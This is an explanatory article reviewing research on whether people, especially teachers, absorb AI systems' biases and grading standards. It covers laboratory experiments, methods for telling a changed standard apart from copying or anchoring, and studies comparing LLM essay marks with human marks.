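In a second task, Glickman and Sharot compared different kinds of machine error. They showed 120 people a cloud of 100 moving dots for one second and asked what percentage were moving to the right. After 30 trials alone, each person worked with three algorithms in turn, for 30 trials each. One was always correct. A biased one was too high by 25 percentage points on average. The third made errors that were just as large on average, but randomly too high or too low.

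As with the faces, people gave their own estimates first. They also had to decide how much weight to give the algorithm's estimate before they saw it, so they had to rely on its record.

People overestimated the rightward dots by 2.7 points when working with the biased algorithm, compared with 0.6 when working alone. The noisy algorithm had no such effect. We would expect this if people were learning from the algorithm, because an error that always goes the same way can be learned, while random errors mostly cancel out. The size of an AI's errors is therefore a poor guide to how much they will affect its users. A marking tool that always gives one mark too many might shift a teacher's threshold, while a tool that makes large errors in both directions might not.

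The effect was small, about two points out of a possible 25. In a follow-up, another 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their average bias grew by about one point per block and reached five points. These people saw the dots clearly and could answer on a fine scale, which may be why they moved a much smaller share of the way towards the machine's answers than the people judging faces did.

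The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points when they worked alone to 13.5, which was also lower than the same people's error with the biased or noisy algorithm. Practice can't easily explain this, since the order of the algorithms varied. People seem to have learned from the algorithm's answers in much the same way whether the answers were right or wrong.

Participants said afterwards that the accurate algorithm had influenced their answers more than the biased one. But when Glickman and Sharot put the gain in accuracy and the gain in bias on a common scale, they found no difference between the two. This doesn't prove that the effects were equal, and no scale can perfectly compare an improvement with a distortion. It is safer to conclude that people underrated the biased algorithm's influence than that they were unaware of it.

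### Pictures from a real AI system

The tissue labels and the dot algorithms were made for the laboratory, but Glickman and Sharot also used a real product, Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. They asked it for 100 headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44% of financial managers.

Participants first looked at photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and black), and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times with varying photographs. Fifty of them then completed 100 trials, each showing three of the AI's pictures for a second and a half. The other fifty saw abstract fractal patterns instead. Everyone then repeated the first task.

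People who saw the AI's pictures chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% after. In the fractal group, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant.

Of Glickman and Sharot's studies, this one is the closest to an unaided test, because the AI's pictures were gone when people made their second set of choices, and they were choosing among real photographs. It also involves a more complex judgement than estimating the proportion of dark dots. People may have come to give race and sex more weight when guessing someone's job, at least temporarily.

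But the question has no right answer for any set of six faces. Participants had just seen 100 screens of "financial managers", and when the question was repeated, some may have guessed the experiment's purpose or taken the pictures as a hint. The comparison group saw fractals, which would not have given them such a hint. Participants also made their second set of choices straight after the pictures, so the images were still fresh in their minds.

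### Are machines more influential than people?

In the faces experiment, a single AI changed people's answers more than a single human partner did. Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that a group of people is harder to resist. He had actors give the same wrong answer one after another, and real participants went along with them. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted his method to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

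The study involved 165 people in Moscow, including a control group that answered alone. One group joined a video call with six actors, most of whom gave their answers before the participant spoke. Another group heard answers they thought came from an AI, but an assistant was playing recordings of a robotic voice. Another heard the same kind of voice give its answer with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave answers that went against what people in the control group usually chose.

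The researchers measured how far people's answers were from full conformity, so a lower score means more influence. The scores were 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 for the AI that gave none. The difference between the human majority and the AI that gave reasons was well within chance (p = 0.60), but both influenced people clearly more than the AI that gave no reasons.

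Some of the conformity in the human group was only public. Participants spoke their answers aloud and then entered them on a private form, and in the human group 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones. The figure was 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% with the AI that gave none. One participant who had heard the AI explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

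Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasoning had genuinely changed people's moral judgements, and that such changes may last. The first claim is plausible, since people had little reason to pretend to a machine. But they filled in the form moments after answering aloud, while the AI's argument was still fresh in their minds, and could have repeated their answers without changing their views. The study did not test anyone later on new dilemmas without the AI, so it measured only whether people followed the AI. It also had no group in which people, rather than the AI, gave reasons, and six actors who argued their case might well have outdone the AI on the private forms too.

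A larger body of evidence concerns persuasion, where an AI or a person tries to change someone's opinion in a text conversation. In two of the studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for expert human persuaders. This suggests a machine can have more influence than a person even when both are free to argue. However, these studies measured opinions on issues rather than standards for judging cases, and the AI was trying to persuade people rather than only labelling a picture.

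### How long does it last?

In all these experiments, people took the unaided tests in the same sitting as they received the AI's advice. Vicente and Matute say their 2023 results show an influence "in the long term", but that is an overstatement, since a task of the same length took people about 13 minutes in their 2026 experiments. The medical-student study calls for future tests after a gap, and Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish whether the bias they found lasts.

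The participants had also learned the rule for Lindsay Syndrome only a few minutes before the AI began to contradict it, and nobody's health depended on their answers. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard Medical School, called the design of the 2023 experiments "almost flawless" as psychology but thought the experiments had very limited implications for physicians. Specialists have years of training and can sometimes use later test results to correct their judgements.

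Vicente and colleagues argue, on the contrary, that if a faulty AI can mislead people on a task as easy as comparing two colours, it could do more damage in complex cases, where its mistakes are harder to spot. Either view could be right, and the answer may depend on how often people find out they were wrong. Teachers rarely find out when they have misjudged an essay, because no one later tells them what mark it deserved.

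Some related research has used longer gaps, with mixed results. *AI out-persuades expert humans* includes a follow-up five to ten months after each person's single conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size but still detectable. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the effects of short conversations were still present after about two weeks, but only 47 people completed the follow-up.

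The radiologists who reread the same chest X-rays weeks later showed no lasting influence from the AI, which makes it less likely that people remember a machine's answer to a particular case for long. This doesn't rule out a change in the radiologists' general standard, which would affect how they read every patient's X-rays, including those for which they had never seen the AI's opinion.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) comes closer to following people's own judgement over time. Participants judged whether information was true or false before, during and after getting help from an AI, in sessions over four weeks. The help continued to improve their accuracy while they had it. But their accuracy on new items that they judged alone afterwards was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than at the start, a steeper fall than on the items they judged before the AI's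 help. The fall alone doesn't show that people had moved towards the AI's way of judging, because they would also score lower if they had stopped making an effort or had become less able to tell true from false.

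## How can a changed standard be told apart from copying, anchoring or learning something true?

By the summer, the English teacher's marks agree with her marking tool's on far more essays than they did in September. She may have adopted the tool's standard, but she may also be copying its marks, reading less carefully, or getting better at marking for reasons unconnected with the tool. Her school needs to find out which has happened because it should respond differently in each case.

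Agreement alone is weak evidence of influence, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out about people who estimate something while they can see a model's prediction. Someone whose final answer is close to the model's may have changed their estimate a lot because of the prediction, or may have had a similar estimate from the start.

### What else could explain growing agreement?

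If the teacher has only been copying, her agreement with the tool should disappear once she marks without it. Giving her new essays prevents her from reusing scores she remembers from the tool. But if her marking gets worse without the tool, that does not show that the tool has damaged her judgement. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* distinguishes losing a useful resource from being changed by it, and argues that only a comparison with people who had a different history can show that someone has been changed.

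Anchoring is harder to rule out. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) treated it as blind reliance on the AI's decision, measured it by how often people agreed with the AI, and tested whether giving them more time would reduce it. That measure works while people can see the AI's advice, but whether anchoring carries over to new cases depends on what they anchored on.

*Anchoring without scale distortion* reports an experiment in which people considered a number for each of several objects, then estimated each object's true value after twelve other questions. Their estimates still moved towards the number they had considered for that object, while the number they had considered just before answering had little effect. This kind of anchor is tied to one case, so it should not affect how someone grades an essay the tool has never scored.

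According to a rival theory called scale distortion, an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not what they think of the object. *Variations on anchoring* describes supporting evidence. When people estimated a wolf's weight and then a giraffe's, the first answer influenced the second only if both were on the same scale. A teacher who has seen hundreds of generous sevens might likewise start giving sevens where she used to give sixes, even on new essays, without thinking any better of the work. To check, the school could ask for her judgement in another form, such as whether a pupil is ready for the next course.

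If a teacher is making less effort, her marks should become more erratic without moving towards the AI tool's. Having her mark the same essay twice, some weeks apart, would show whether they have become erratic. However, tiredness can also push judgements in one direction. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty and not because they get worse at telling good items from bad. If a tired teacher lets more faults pass and the tool is generous, tiredness alone will move her marks towards its scores.

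People also respond to what they think is expected of them. A teacher who knows that the test is about AI may give the marks she thinks the researchers want. At work, she may mark as the tool would because her head of department compares her marks with the tool's. That would be strategic adaptation, in which she changes her work to suit an expected evaluator without coming to share the evaluator's standard. In either case, the shift could persist when she is tested without the tool, but it should weaken if she sees no connection between the test and the tool.

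The teacher may also agree more with the tool because her judgements are becoming more accurate with experience. If the tool is usually right, this will happen even if she ignores it. People's judgements do shift without any help. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* reanalysed an experiment in which Corbett and Tangen tried to correct strong misconceptions about psychology. One group talked to an AI about something neutral, and their belief in the misconception fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale over the next two months, although nobody had tried to correct it. Part of the fall may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers had picked each person's most strongly held misconception, and extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time.

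| Explanation | New essays marked without the tool | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Her old marks return | The unaided test is enough |
| Anchoring on one essay's score | Her old marks return | The unaided test is enough |
| Anchoring on the scale | Marks shift, but her opinions don't | Ask for the judgement in another form |
| Reduced effort | Marks become more erratic | Have her mark some essays twice |
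| Guessing what others want | Marks shift while she connects the test with the tool | Present the test as unrelated |
| Shared movement toward the truth | She agrees more where the tool is right | Include essays that the tool gets wrong |
| A changed standard | She agrees more, even where the tool is wrong | All of the above |

The essays the tool marks wrongly are the most informative, because a teacher who has learned to mark well and one who has learned to mark like the tool will give the same score whenever the tool is right. The tissue-sample experiments separated these two kinds of learning by making the AI wrong about one type of sample. This design can't detect when someone has learned only true things from an AI, because their judgments look the same as those of someone who learned them elsewhere. To detect that, researchers need to compare AI users with similar people who never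 used it.

### Measuring sensitivity and threshold

Even a clear shift on an unaided test could be a change in how strict the teacher is or in how well she tells good essays from bad. Overall accuracy mixes the two, but researchers can separate them using signal detection theory.

We can model the teacher as forming an impression of each essay's quality. Good essays make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so some bad essays seem better than some good ones. She passes every essay whose impression is above her threshold. Her sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad essays, relative to how much the impressions vary.

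Nobody can observe these impressions, but two percentages are enough to estimate both quantities. *H* is the share of good essays she passes and *F* is the share of bad essays she passes, with a panel of experienced examiners deciding which essays are good. The formulas that Stanislaw and Todorov give are:

sensitivity: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 20% gives −0.84. A *d′* of zero means she can't tell good essays from bad, and a higher *d′* means she tells them apart better. A *c* of zero means she favours neither passing nor failing, a positive *c* means she is strict, and a negative *c* means she is lenient.

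Before the tool arrived, suppose the teacher passed 80% of good essays and 20% of bad ones:

*d′* = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68

*c* = −½ (0.84 − 0.84) = 0

She then works for a term with a harsh AI. On an unaided test she passes 60% of good essays and 8% of bad ones, and z gives 0.25 and −1.41:

*d′* = 0.25 − (−1.41) = 1.66

*c* = −½ (0.25 − 1.41) = 0.58

Her sensitivity has hardly changed, so she can still tell good essays from bad about as well as before. But her threshold has risen by more than half a standard deviation, so an essay now has to be better for her to pass it.

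The table compares her with two imaginary colleagues who started from the same position. The accuracy column assumes that half the essays are good.

| Teacher | Good essays passed | Bad essays passed | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Became stricter | 60% | 8% | 76% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Became less discerning | 76% | 24% | 76% | 1.41 | 0 |
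| Became more discerning | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |

The stricter teacher and the less discerning one are equally accurate but need different remedies. The stricter one might only need to be shown where the pass mark is, while the other has to read more closely or relearn what a good essay looks like.

The teacher's accuracy also depends on how many of the essays are good. If forty out of sixty were good, becoming stricter would reduce her correct decisions from 48 to about 42. If only twenty were good, the same change would increase her correct decisions from 48 to about 49. A school that tracked accuracy could therefore see a decline in one class and a slight improvement in another, even though her standard had changed in the same way in both.

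This problem arose in an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, who had medical students practise an invented diagnosis with an AI and then work alone. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* reanalysed their data for 30 of the later cases, which depended on a diagnostic sign that nobody had told the students about. Students who had received feedback on every answer during practice got 56% of these cases right, compared with 48% for those who had seen only the AI's advice and 46% for those who had also seen its confidence. Cabitza and Vicente interpreted this as learning.

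But the correct answer to all 30 cases was "positive", so a student could do better on them either by discovering the hidden sign or by becoming readier to say "positive". With no negative cases among the 30, there is no *F* to put in the formula, and sensitivity cannot be separated from threshold. On the other 40 cases, the feedback group did slightly worse than the other two groups (74%, against 78% and 80%), and overall accuracy was about the same in all three.

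### What signal detection can miss

A shift in *c* can come from instructions alone. *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias* reports an experiment in which researchers sometimes told participants to concentrate on finding targets and at other times to avoid false alarms. The average *c* moved from −0.13 to 0.73, a bigger change than our teacher's, while sensitivity stayed similar. This doesn't show that the participants adopted a lasting new standard. Similarly, Stanislaw and Todorov note that hypnotised people sometimes recall more but also report more things that never happened, so hypnosis may only make them more willing to mention doubtful memories. We would therefore expect a shift in threshold both from someone trying to please the experimenter and from someone whose standard has changed.

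The formulas can't show whether the teacher demands more of an essay or the same essay now seems worse to her. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*, a study of vision, explains that the data show only where the threshold lies relative to a person's impressions, so moving the threshold produces the same results as moving all the impressions. Her pupils get the same marks either way, but the difference might matter to someone trying to undo the change.

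*d′* is independent of the threshold only if the impressions of good and bad essays both follow bell curves with the same spread. You can test this assumption with graded marks, but not with pass-or-fail decisions. Also, z has no finite value for a share of 0% or 100%, which is a problem when the task is easy, as it was for the medical students judging tissue samples. One common fix is to add half a case to the number passed and one to the total, separately for good and bad essays. If she passes none of 20 bad essays, *F* becomes 0.5 ÷ 21, or 2.4%. Advocates of this correction apply it to everyone, not just to people with perfect scores.

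### Working out a judge's weights

Signal detection also can't distinguish a change in weights from a loss of discernment. If the teacher starts to value polish over argument, she will pass some smooth, thin essays that the panel calls bad and fail some awkward, clever ones that it calls good. *H* falls and *F* rises, so she looks just like the less discerning teacher in the table, although she may be reading as carefully as ever.

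*Policy capturing* can estimate how much weight a judge gives each feature of a case. The researcher collects the judge's decisions on many cases, scores each case on the features that might matter, and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the decisions.

For the essays, independent readers could score argument and polish out of ten, and the regression would be:

mark = *a* + *w*₁ × argument + *w*₂ × polish

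Here *a* reflects her general generosity, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are her weights. In this example, *a* is zero both before and after she uses the tool, but her weights change from 0.7 for argument and 0.3 for polish to 0.4 and 0.6. With a pass mark of five, three essays are marked as follows.

| Essay | Argument | Polish | Mark before | Mark after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever but awkward | 8 | 2 | 6.2 (pass) | 4.4 (fail) |
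| Smooth but thin | 2 | 8 | 3.8 (fail) | 5.6 (pass) |
| Solid on both | 6 | 6 | 6.0 (pass) | 6.0 (pass) |

Her average mark is 5.3 both times and two of the three essays pass both times, but two pupils have swapped places.

The same regression on the tool's scores gives the tool's weights. If these are 0.2 for argument and 0.8 for polish, her weight on argument has moved 60% of the way to the tool's, from 0.7 to 0.4. Carelessness would scatter her marks more widely around the regression's predictions, but there is no reason to expect it to move her weights towards the tool's.

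The method works only if the features vary separately. Pupils who argue well often write well too, and if argument and polish always rose together, researchers could not use a regression to tell which of them the teacher was rewarding. They can deal with this by choosing or writing essays that are strong on one and weak on the other. A feature they did not score can also mislead them. If polished essays tend to be longer and the teacher has started to reward length, the regression will attribute the effect of length to polish.

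*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) offers some evidence of how weights might change. It studied people as they checked an AI's predictions against explanations of how it had reached them. Participants looked for features that the AI seemed to have misjudged, but sometimes revised their own intuitions about those features. One said of a feature, "I agree that it is important, but I'm surprised by the magnitude." A careful reviewer might therefore adopt the AI's weights while checking them. However, participants made these remarks while looking at the AI's explanations, and only a test without the AI could show whether they kept the new weights.

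### Controlling for the truth on Metaculus

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't usually plant errors in an AI's advice, but they can still test whether people's answers moved towards the AI's by more than becoming more accurate would explain. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tried this with forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events and later find out what happened.

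Spiro took 179 yes-or-no questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. In 2025 he asked three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same questions to see in which direction an AI would have moved the crowd's forecasts.

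The crowd had moved in the models' direction. The correlation between its shift and the gap between the models' forecast and its own earlier one was 0.20, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). But both might have been heading for the right answer, so Spiro fitted a regression with two kinds of pull:

shift = β₀ + β₁ × resolution pull + β₂ × LLM pull

*Resolution pull* is the actual outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) minus the crowd's earlier forecast. *LLM pull* is the models' forecast minus the crowd's earlier forecast. β₂ estimates how far the crowd moved towards the models' forecast among questions with the same resolution pull.

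The estimated coefficients were 0.061 for resolution pull and 0.023 for LLM pull, with an intercept of −0.015. Suppose the crowd's forecast was 40%, the models' forecast was 70% and the event happened. The resolution pull would be 0.60 and the LLM pull 0.30. The regression then attributes a rise of 3.7 points to the truth and 0.7 points to the models, and the intercept subtracts 1.5 points.

The 0.7 points could easily be due to chance, because the coefficient for LLM pull (β₂) was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The data do not establish Spiro's claim that the shared movement towards truth fully explains the original correlation. The 95% confidence interval for β₂ runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the models' pull could have been zero or larger than the estimated pull of the truth. If the true effect was the size Spiro estimated, the study had a 23% chance of detecting it. He suggests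 that about 500 questions would be enough for an adequate test, but it would take about 1,300 if standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, as they usually do.

The setting also made an effect hard to find. Metaculus forecasters are experienced, and the site's crowd forecast is a kind of median, so a few people copying a chatbot would barely move it. ChatGPT had been available for only about two months. None of the three models had come out by then, so Spiro measured the influence of systems that the forecasters could not yet have consulted.

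A significant result would also have been hard to interpret, because people's forecasts can influence the models' forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's training data may contain the human forecasts that researchers later compare it with. If a model queried in 2025 had learned from the crowd's 2023 forecasts, the crowd might appear to have moved towards the model when the model had copied the crowd. Spiro flagged 27% of his full set of 568 questions because the models had probably seen the answers.

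Another of Spiro's tests supports the same conclusion. He compared the topics where the models overestimated probabilities with those where the crowd did. The two patterns were already similar on questions resolved before ChatGPT existed (a correlation of 0.87), and the similarity weakened afterwards. With only five topics, the change could be chance. But the early match can't have come from people using ChatGPT. Language models learn from what people write, so similar judgments don't necessarily show that people copied a model.

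A school could borrow the regression by using the examiners' panel as its source of truth:

change in mark = β₀ + β₁ × (panel's mark − old mark) + β₂ × (tool's mark − old mark)

The old mark appears in all three terms, which can make the teacher seem to have moved towards both the panel and the tool when she hasn't. If she happened to mark an essay too low the first time, her second mark will probably be higher than her first, and so will the panel's and the tool's marks. This matters less for the median of a large crowd than for one tired teacher. Colleagues who never used the tool would show the same false movement, so the school could compare her β₂ with theirs.

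### When is it rational to adopt a machine's standard?

None of these methods shows that a changed standard is a bad one, since becoming more like an accurate AI is what successful learning would look like. A simple model shows when moving towards an AI pays off. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats each piece of advice as something a person can accept or reject, and calculates the accuracy that results. Take the case of someone who can't tell good advice from bad, and who therefore switches to the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong. The model then reduces to:

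final accuracy = own accuracy + switching rate × (AI's accuracy − own accuracy)

A teacher who is right about 70% of essays might switch to a tool's answer half the time when they disagree. Her accuracy would rise to 75% if the tool were right about 80% of essays, but fall to 65% if it were right about only 60%. Switching helps her exactly when the tool is more accurate than she is. The Metaculus crowd had little reason to move towards the three models' forecasts, since its own were considerably more accurate. The models had seen only each question's title and background.

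The formula describes following, but similar reasoning applies to adopting a standard. Some researchers deliberately use AI to change people's standards, intending the change to carry over to decisions made without it. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) describes a system designed to teach people to make fairer decisions about others without AI help, because an AI can't always assist in situations such as face-to-face meetings.

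However, a more accurate machine may still have the wrong threshold. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out the standard view that the best threshold depends on how beneficial or harmful each outcome is. When our teacher became stricter, she failed 20 more of every 100 good essays and passed 12 fewer of every 100 bad ones. If good and bad essays are equally common, this is an improvement only if passing a bad essay is more than about 1.67 times as harmful as failing a good one (20 ÷ 12). Even a tool that is excellent at ranking essays may not settle how harmful each error is, because that depends on what the school owes its pupils.

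A threshold that suits one setting may also be wrong for another. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews many experiments in which people adjusted their thresholds too little when the consequences of errors or the proportion of positive cases changed. A teacher who learned a strict threshold from a tool built for competitive scholarship essays might then grade ordinary homework too strictly.

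A tool can also be accurate overall without each of its weights being right. It might score most essays more accurately than the teacher does, yet reward polish only because good essays in its training data happened to be polished. She would then have reason to trust its scores, but not to copy the weight it gives to polish.

Moving towards a more accurate tool can be rational for one person but still harm a group. Averaging many people's judgements works well because their errors partly cancel out. When Spiro compared the three models' errors on 568 questions, the average correlation between them was 0.77, while he cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If every teacher in a department moved towards the same more accurate tool, each might mark better, but they would tend to misjudge the same essays.

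## Do teachers take on an AI's grading standards?

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an online experiment that tested how 1,339 schoolteachers across Greece responded to a wrong suggested mark. Each teacher first marked a sample exercise without help, so the researchers could measure how generously they marked. They then saw a pupil's answers to another exercise in their own subject, with a suggested score of five out of ten that was always wrong. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and others that an algorithmic grading system had.

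The pupil's work had five parts, and a checklist showed which were correct. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair score was eight and the five was harsh. For the others, only one part was correct, so the fair score was two and the five was lenient. Teachers then entered the score they thought the work deserved. The table shows how far, on average, that score was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the five would be three points away.

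| Suggested score | Gap if a colleague gave it | Gap if an AI gave it | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 for work worth 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (5 for work worth 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the five was harsh, teachers ended up a fraction of a mark further from the fair score if they thought an AI had given it. The paper's headline figure is a 22% larger gap from the fair score, after adjusting for factors such as the teachers' subject, age and experience. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or 14%.

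The label made no significant difference when the five was lenient. The interval includes an effect of 0.30, so this result alone doesn't show that the label matters less for lenient scores. But Goulas and colleagues found a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases when they analysed all the teachers together.

They also write that scepticism about lenient AI scores led teachers to "fully close the gap". The averages don't support this, because teachers who saw a lenient AI score were still 1.81 points from the fair one, further than those who saw a harsh AI score. The suggested five may have pulled their marks up, or they may have wanted to give a struggling pupil some credit for trying. Nobody marked the same work without a suggested score, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label but not of the five itself.

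### Did teachers mistake harshness for competence?

After marking, teachers rated whoever had given the five on ability, fairness and three other qualities, from −5 to 5. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence and therefore leave a harsh AI's score alone. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. In the harsh case, the researchers attribute 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. (The two overlap, which is why they add up to more than 100%.)

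The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result. Teachers gave their ratings after marking, so a teacher who had just left the five unchanged had a reason to think well of whoever gave it. Goulas and colleagues accept that this part of their evidence is only suggestive.

The ratings are also hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation of the harsh case, which requires teachers to have rated the AI as more able than the colleague. The paper reports that they rated the AI as less able in both the harsh and lenient cases. Their ratings of the AI were about the same in both, while their ratings of the colleague changed, and the gap was largest in the lenient case. So harshness seems to have lowered teachers' opinion of the colleague without raising their opinion of the AI. Perhaps teachers overrule a colleague who seems mean, but don't think of a machine as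 mean.

The teachers were, on average, reluctant to let AI grade. On a scale from −5 to 5, they rated their willingness at −1.03 and the ethical acceptability of AI grading at −1.33, although 48% used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way," Megalokonomou said in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026).

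The data don't show that the most distrustful teachers were the ones who deferred, because the contrast is between averages. The AI label had an effect of 0.49 points among teachers who considered themselves good with technology and no clear effect among the rest, although the differences between such groups were uncertain. The teachers' distrust also may not have extended to tasks such as counting correct answers. About three quarters of their critical comments concerned moral blind spots, such as whether an AI would make allowances for a pupil who had been ill.

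The experiment measured whether teachers followed the suggested score. Each teacher marked one piece of work with that score in view, and the only unaided marking came beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether anyone marked the next pupil more harshly. The checklist also made the fair score easy to work out, which is rarely possible with an essay.

### Are AI tools harsh markers?

If teachers are more likely to accept harsh marks from an AI, it matters whether real tools mark harshly. In several studies, AI models marked work that people had already marked. ETS, an American testing company, gave GPT-4o 13,121 school essays, according to FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays*. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compared 18 models on essays marked from one to six, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared models on 977 essays from ENEM,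 Brazil's national school-leaving exam.

Two studies tested AI marking on university work. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), three models marked 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five models marked short essays from a physics course at Durham, some of them written by an AI.

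| Study | AI's average mark | Spread of AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEd (ETS data) | 2.8 out of 6 (humans 3.7) | 3 top marks (humans 732) |
| *Close in Order, Off in Scale* | From 0.49 below humans to 0.28 above, out of 6 | 97% of marks were 2, 3 or 4 (humans 85%) |
| *LLM Judges as Raters* | From 189 below humans to 30 above, out of 1,000 | |
| Corsi and colleagues | 0.8 to 4.2 below humans, out of 100 | 46% to 83% of the human standard deviation |
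| Yeadon and colleagues, no mark scheme | 52.4 out of 100 (humans 66.3) | Standard deviation 11.0 (humans 6.1) |
| Yeadon and colleagues, with marked examples | 64.0 out of 100 (humans 66.3) | Standard deviation 4.3 (humans 6.1) |

Most of the models were harsher than people, but they differed widely from one another. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, were 219 points apart on average. *LLM Judges as Raters* also used a set of essays that two trained people had marked. Those people's average marks differed by 1% of the scale or less, while the models' averages differed by 15% to 33%. Switching tools could therefore change the standard a school's teachers see far more than switching trained examiners would.

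Models from the same maker don't seem to share a grading standard either. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, one DeepSeek model matched the human average almost exactly, while another DeepSeek model was the most lenient of all 18 models. A school that switched models might not notice the difference if it only checked whether the tool ranked essays as its teachers did, because two tools can match teachers' rankings equally well while one grades much more harshly.

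### Marks that bunch in the middle

The models are more alike in how they spread their marks. They tend to avoid both ends of the scale, marking weak work too high and strong work too low. Corsi and colleagues found that, on average, the models marked work that had earned a First, the top class of British degree, 11.9 marks too low, and work that had earned less than 50 marks 11.6 too high. A ten-mark difference between two assignments shrank to about three. *MAGIC* (2025), which tested a smaller model on essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, found the same pattern.

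Some of the 11.9-mark shortfall arises because extreme marks tend to be less extreme on a second marking, but that doesn't explain why the models' marks had a smaller spread overall.

Not every study finds bunching. *Man vs Machine* (Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov, 2024) found that two older versions of ChatGPT gave economics students more extreme grades than a human marker did. When they had no examples to copy, the Durham models also spread their marks more widely than people did. However, Yeadon and colleagues pooled the marks of five models, so some of that spread probably came from some models marking more harshly than others.

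A teacher who adopted a standard that bunches marks towards the middle would become more lenient with weak essays and harsher with strong ones. Suppose her tool halves every essay's distance from six. An essay she would have given a nine gets 7.5, and one she would have given a four gets a five. If she came to mark this way herself, the weaker essay would pass and the stronger one would lose its top mark, because she would have lowered her threshold for a pass and raised her threshold for a nine.

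Most of the checks a school might run would miss this change. If the teacher's average score was six, it would still be six, and she would rank the essays in the same order. In the regression that estimates a judge's weights, her weights for argument and polish would both halve, from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.35 and 0.15, and the constant would rise from zero to three. The ratio between the two weights would stay the same, but an improvement in either argument or polish would raise an essay's score by half as much as before.

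Using several tools wouldn't necessarily help. The three models that Corsi and colleagues tested all marked too high or all marked too low on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if the models' errors were unrelated. In some of those cases, the models may have been right and the human marker wrong. But averaging the models' marks did not remove the bunching.

### The prompt and the university matter too

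A model's standard also depends on its instructions. In the Durham study, giving the models the mark scheme raised their average mark only from 52.4 to 53.6. Adding five marked sets of essays as examples raised it to 64.0, so models that had marked very harshly became roughly as generous as the human markers.

The models had not learned to recognise a good physics essay, though. With the examples, the correlation between their ranking of the essays and the human ranking was almost zero (0.03). The five human markers hardly agreed with each other either (0.05), so there was no shared ranking for the models to learn. The models could still copy the typical mark, so a teacher who saw that the tool's marks looked normal might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that it could tell which essays were better.

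Corsi and colleagues tried 27 versions of their prompt on each model. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks depending on the prompt, but GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Giving Gemini the university's full marking criteria made it less accurate. Warning the models not to bunch their marks helped none of them and made Claude slightly worse.

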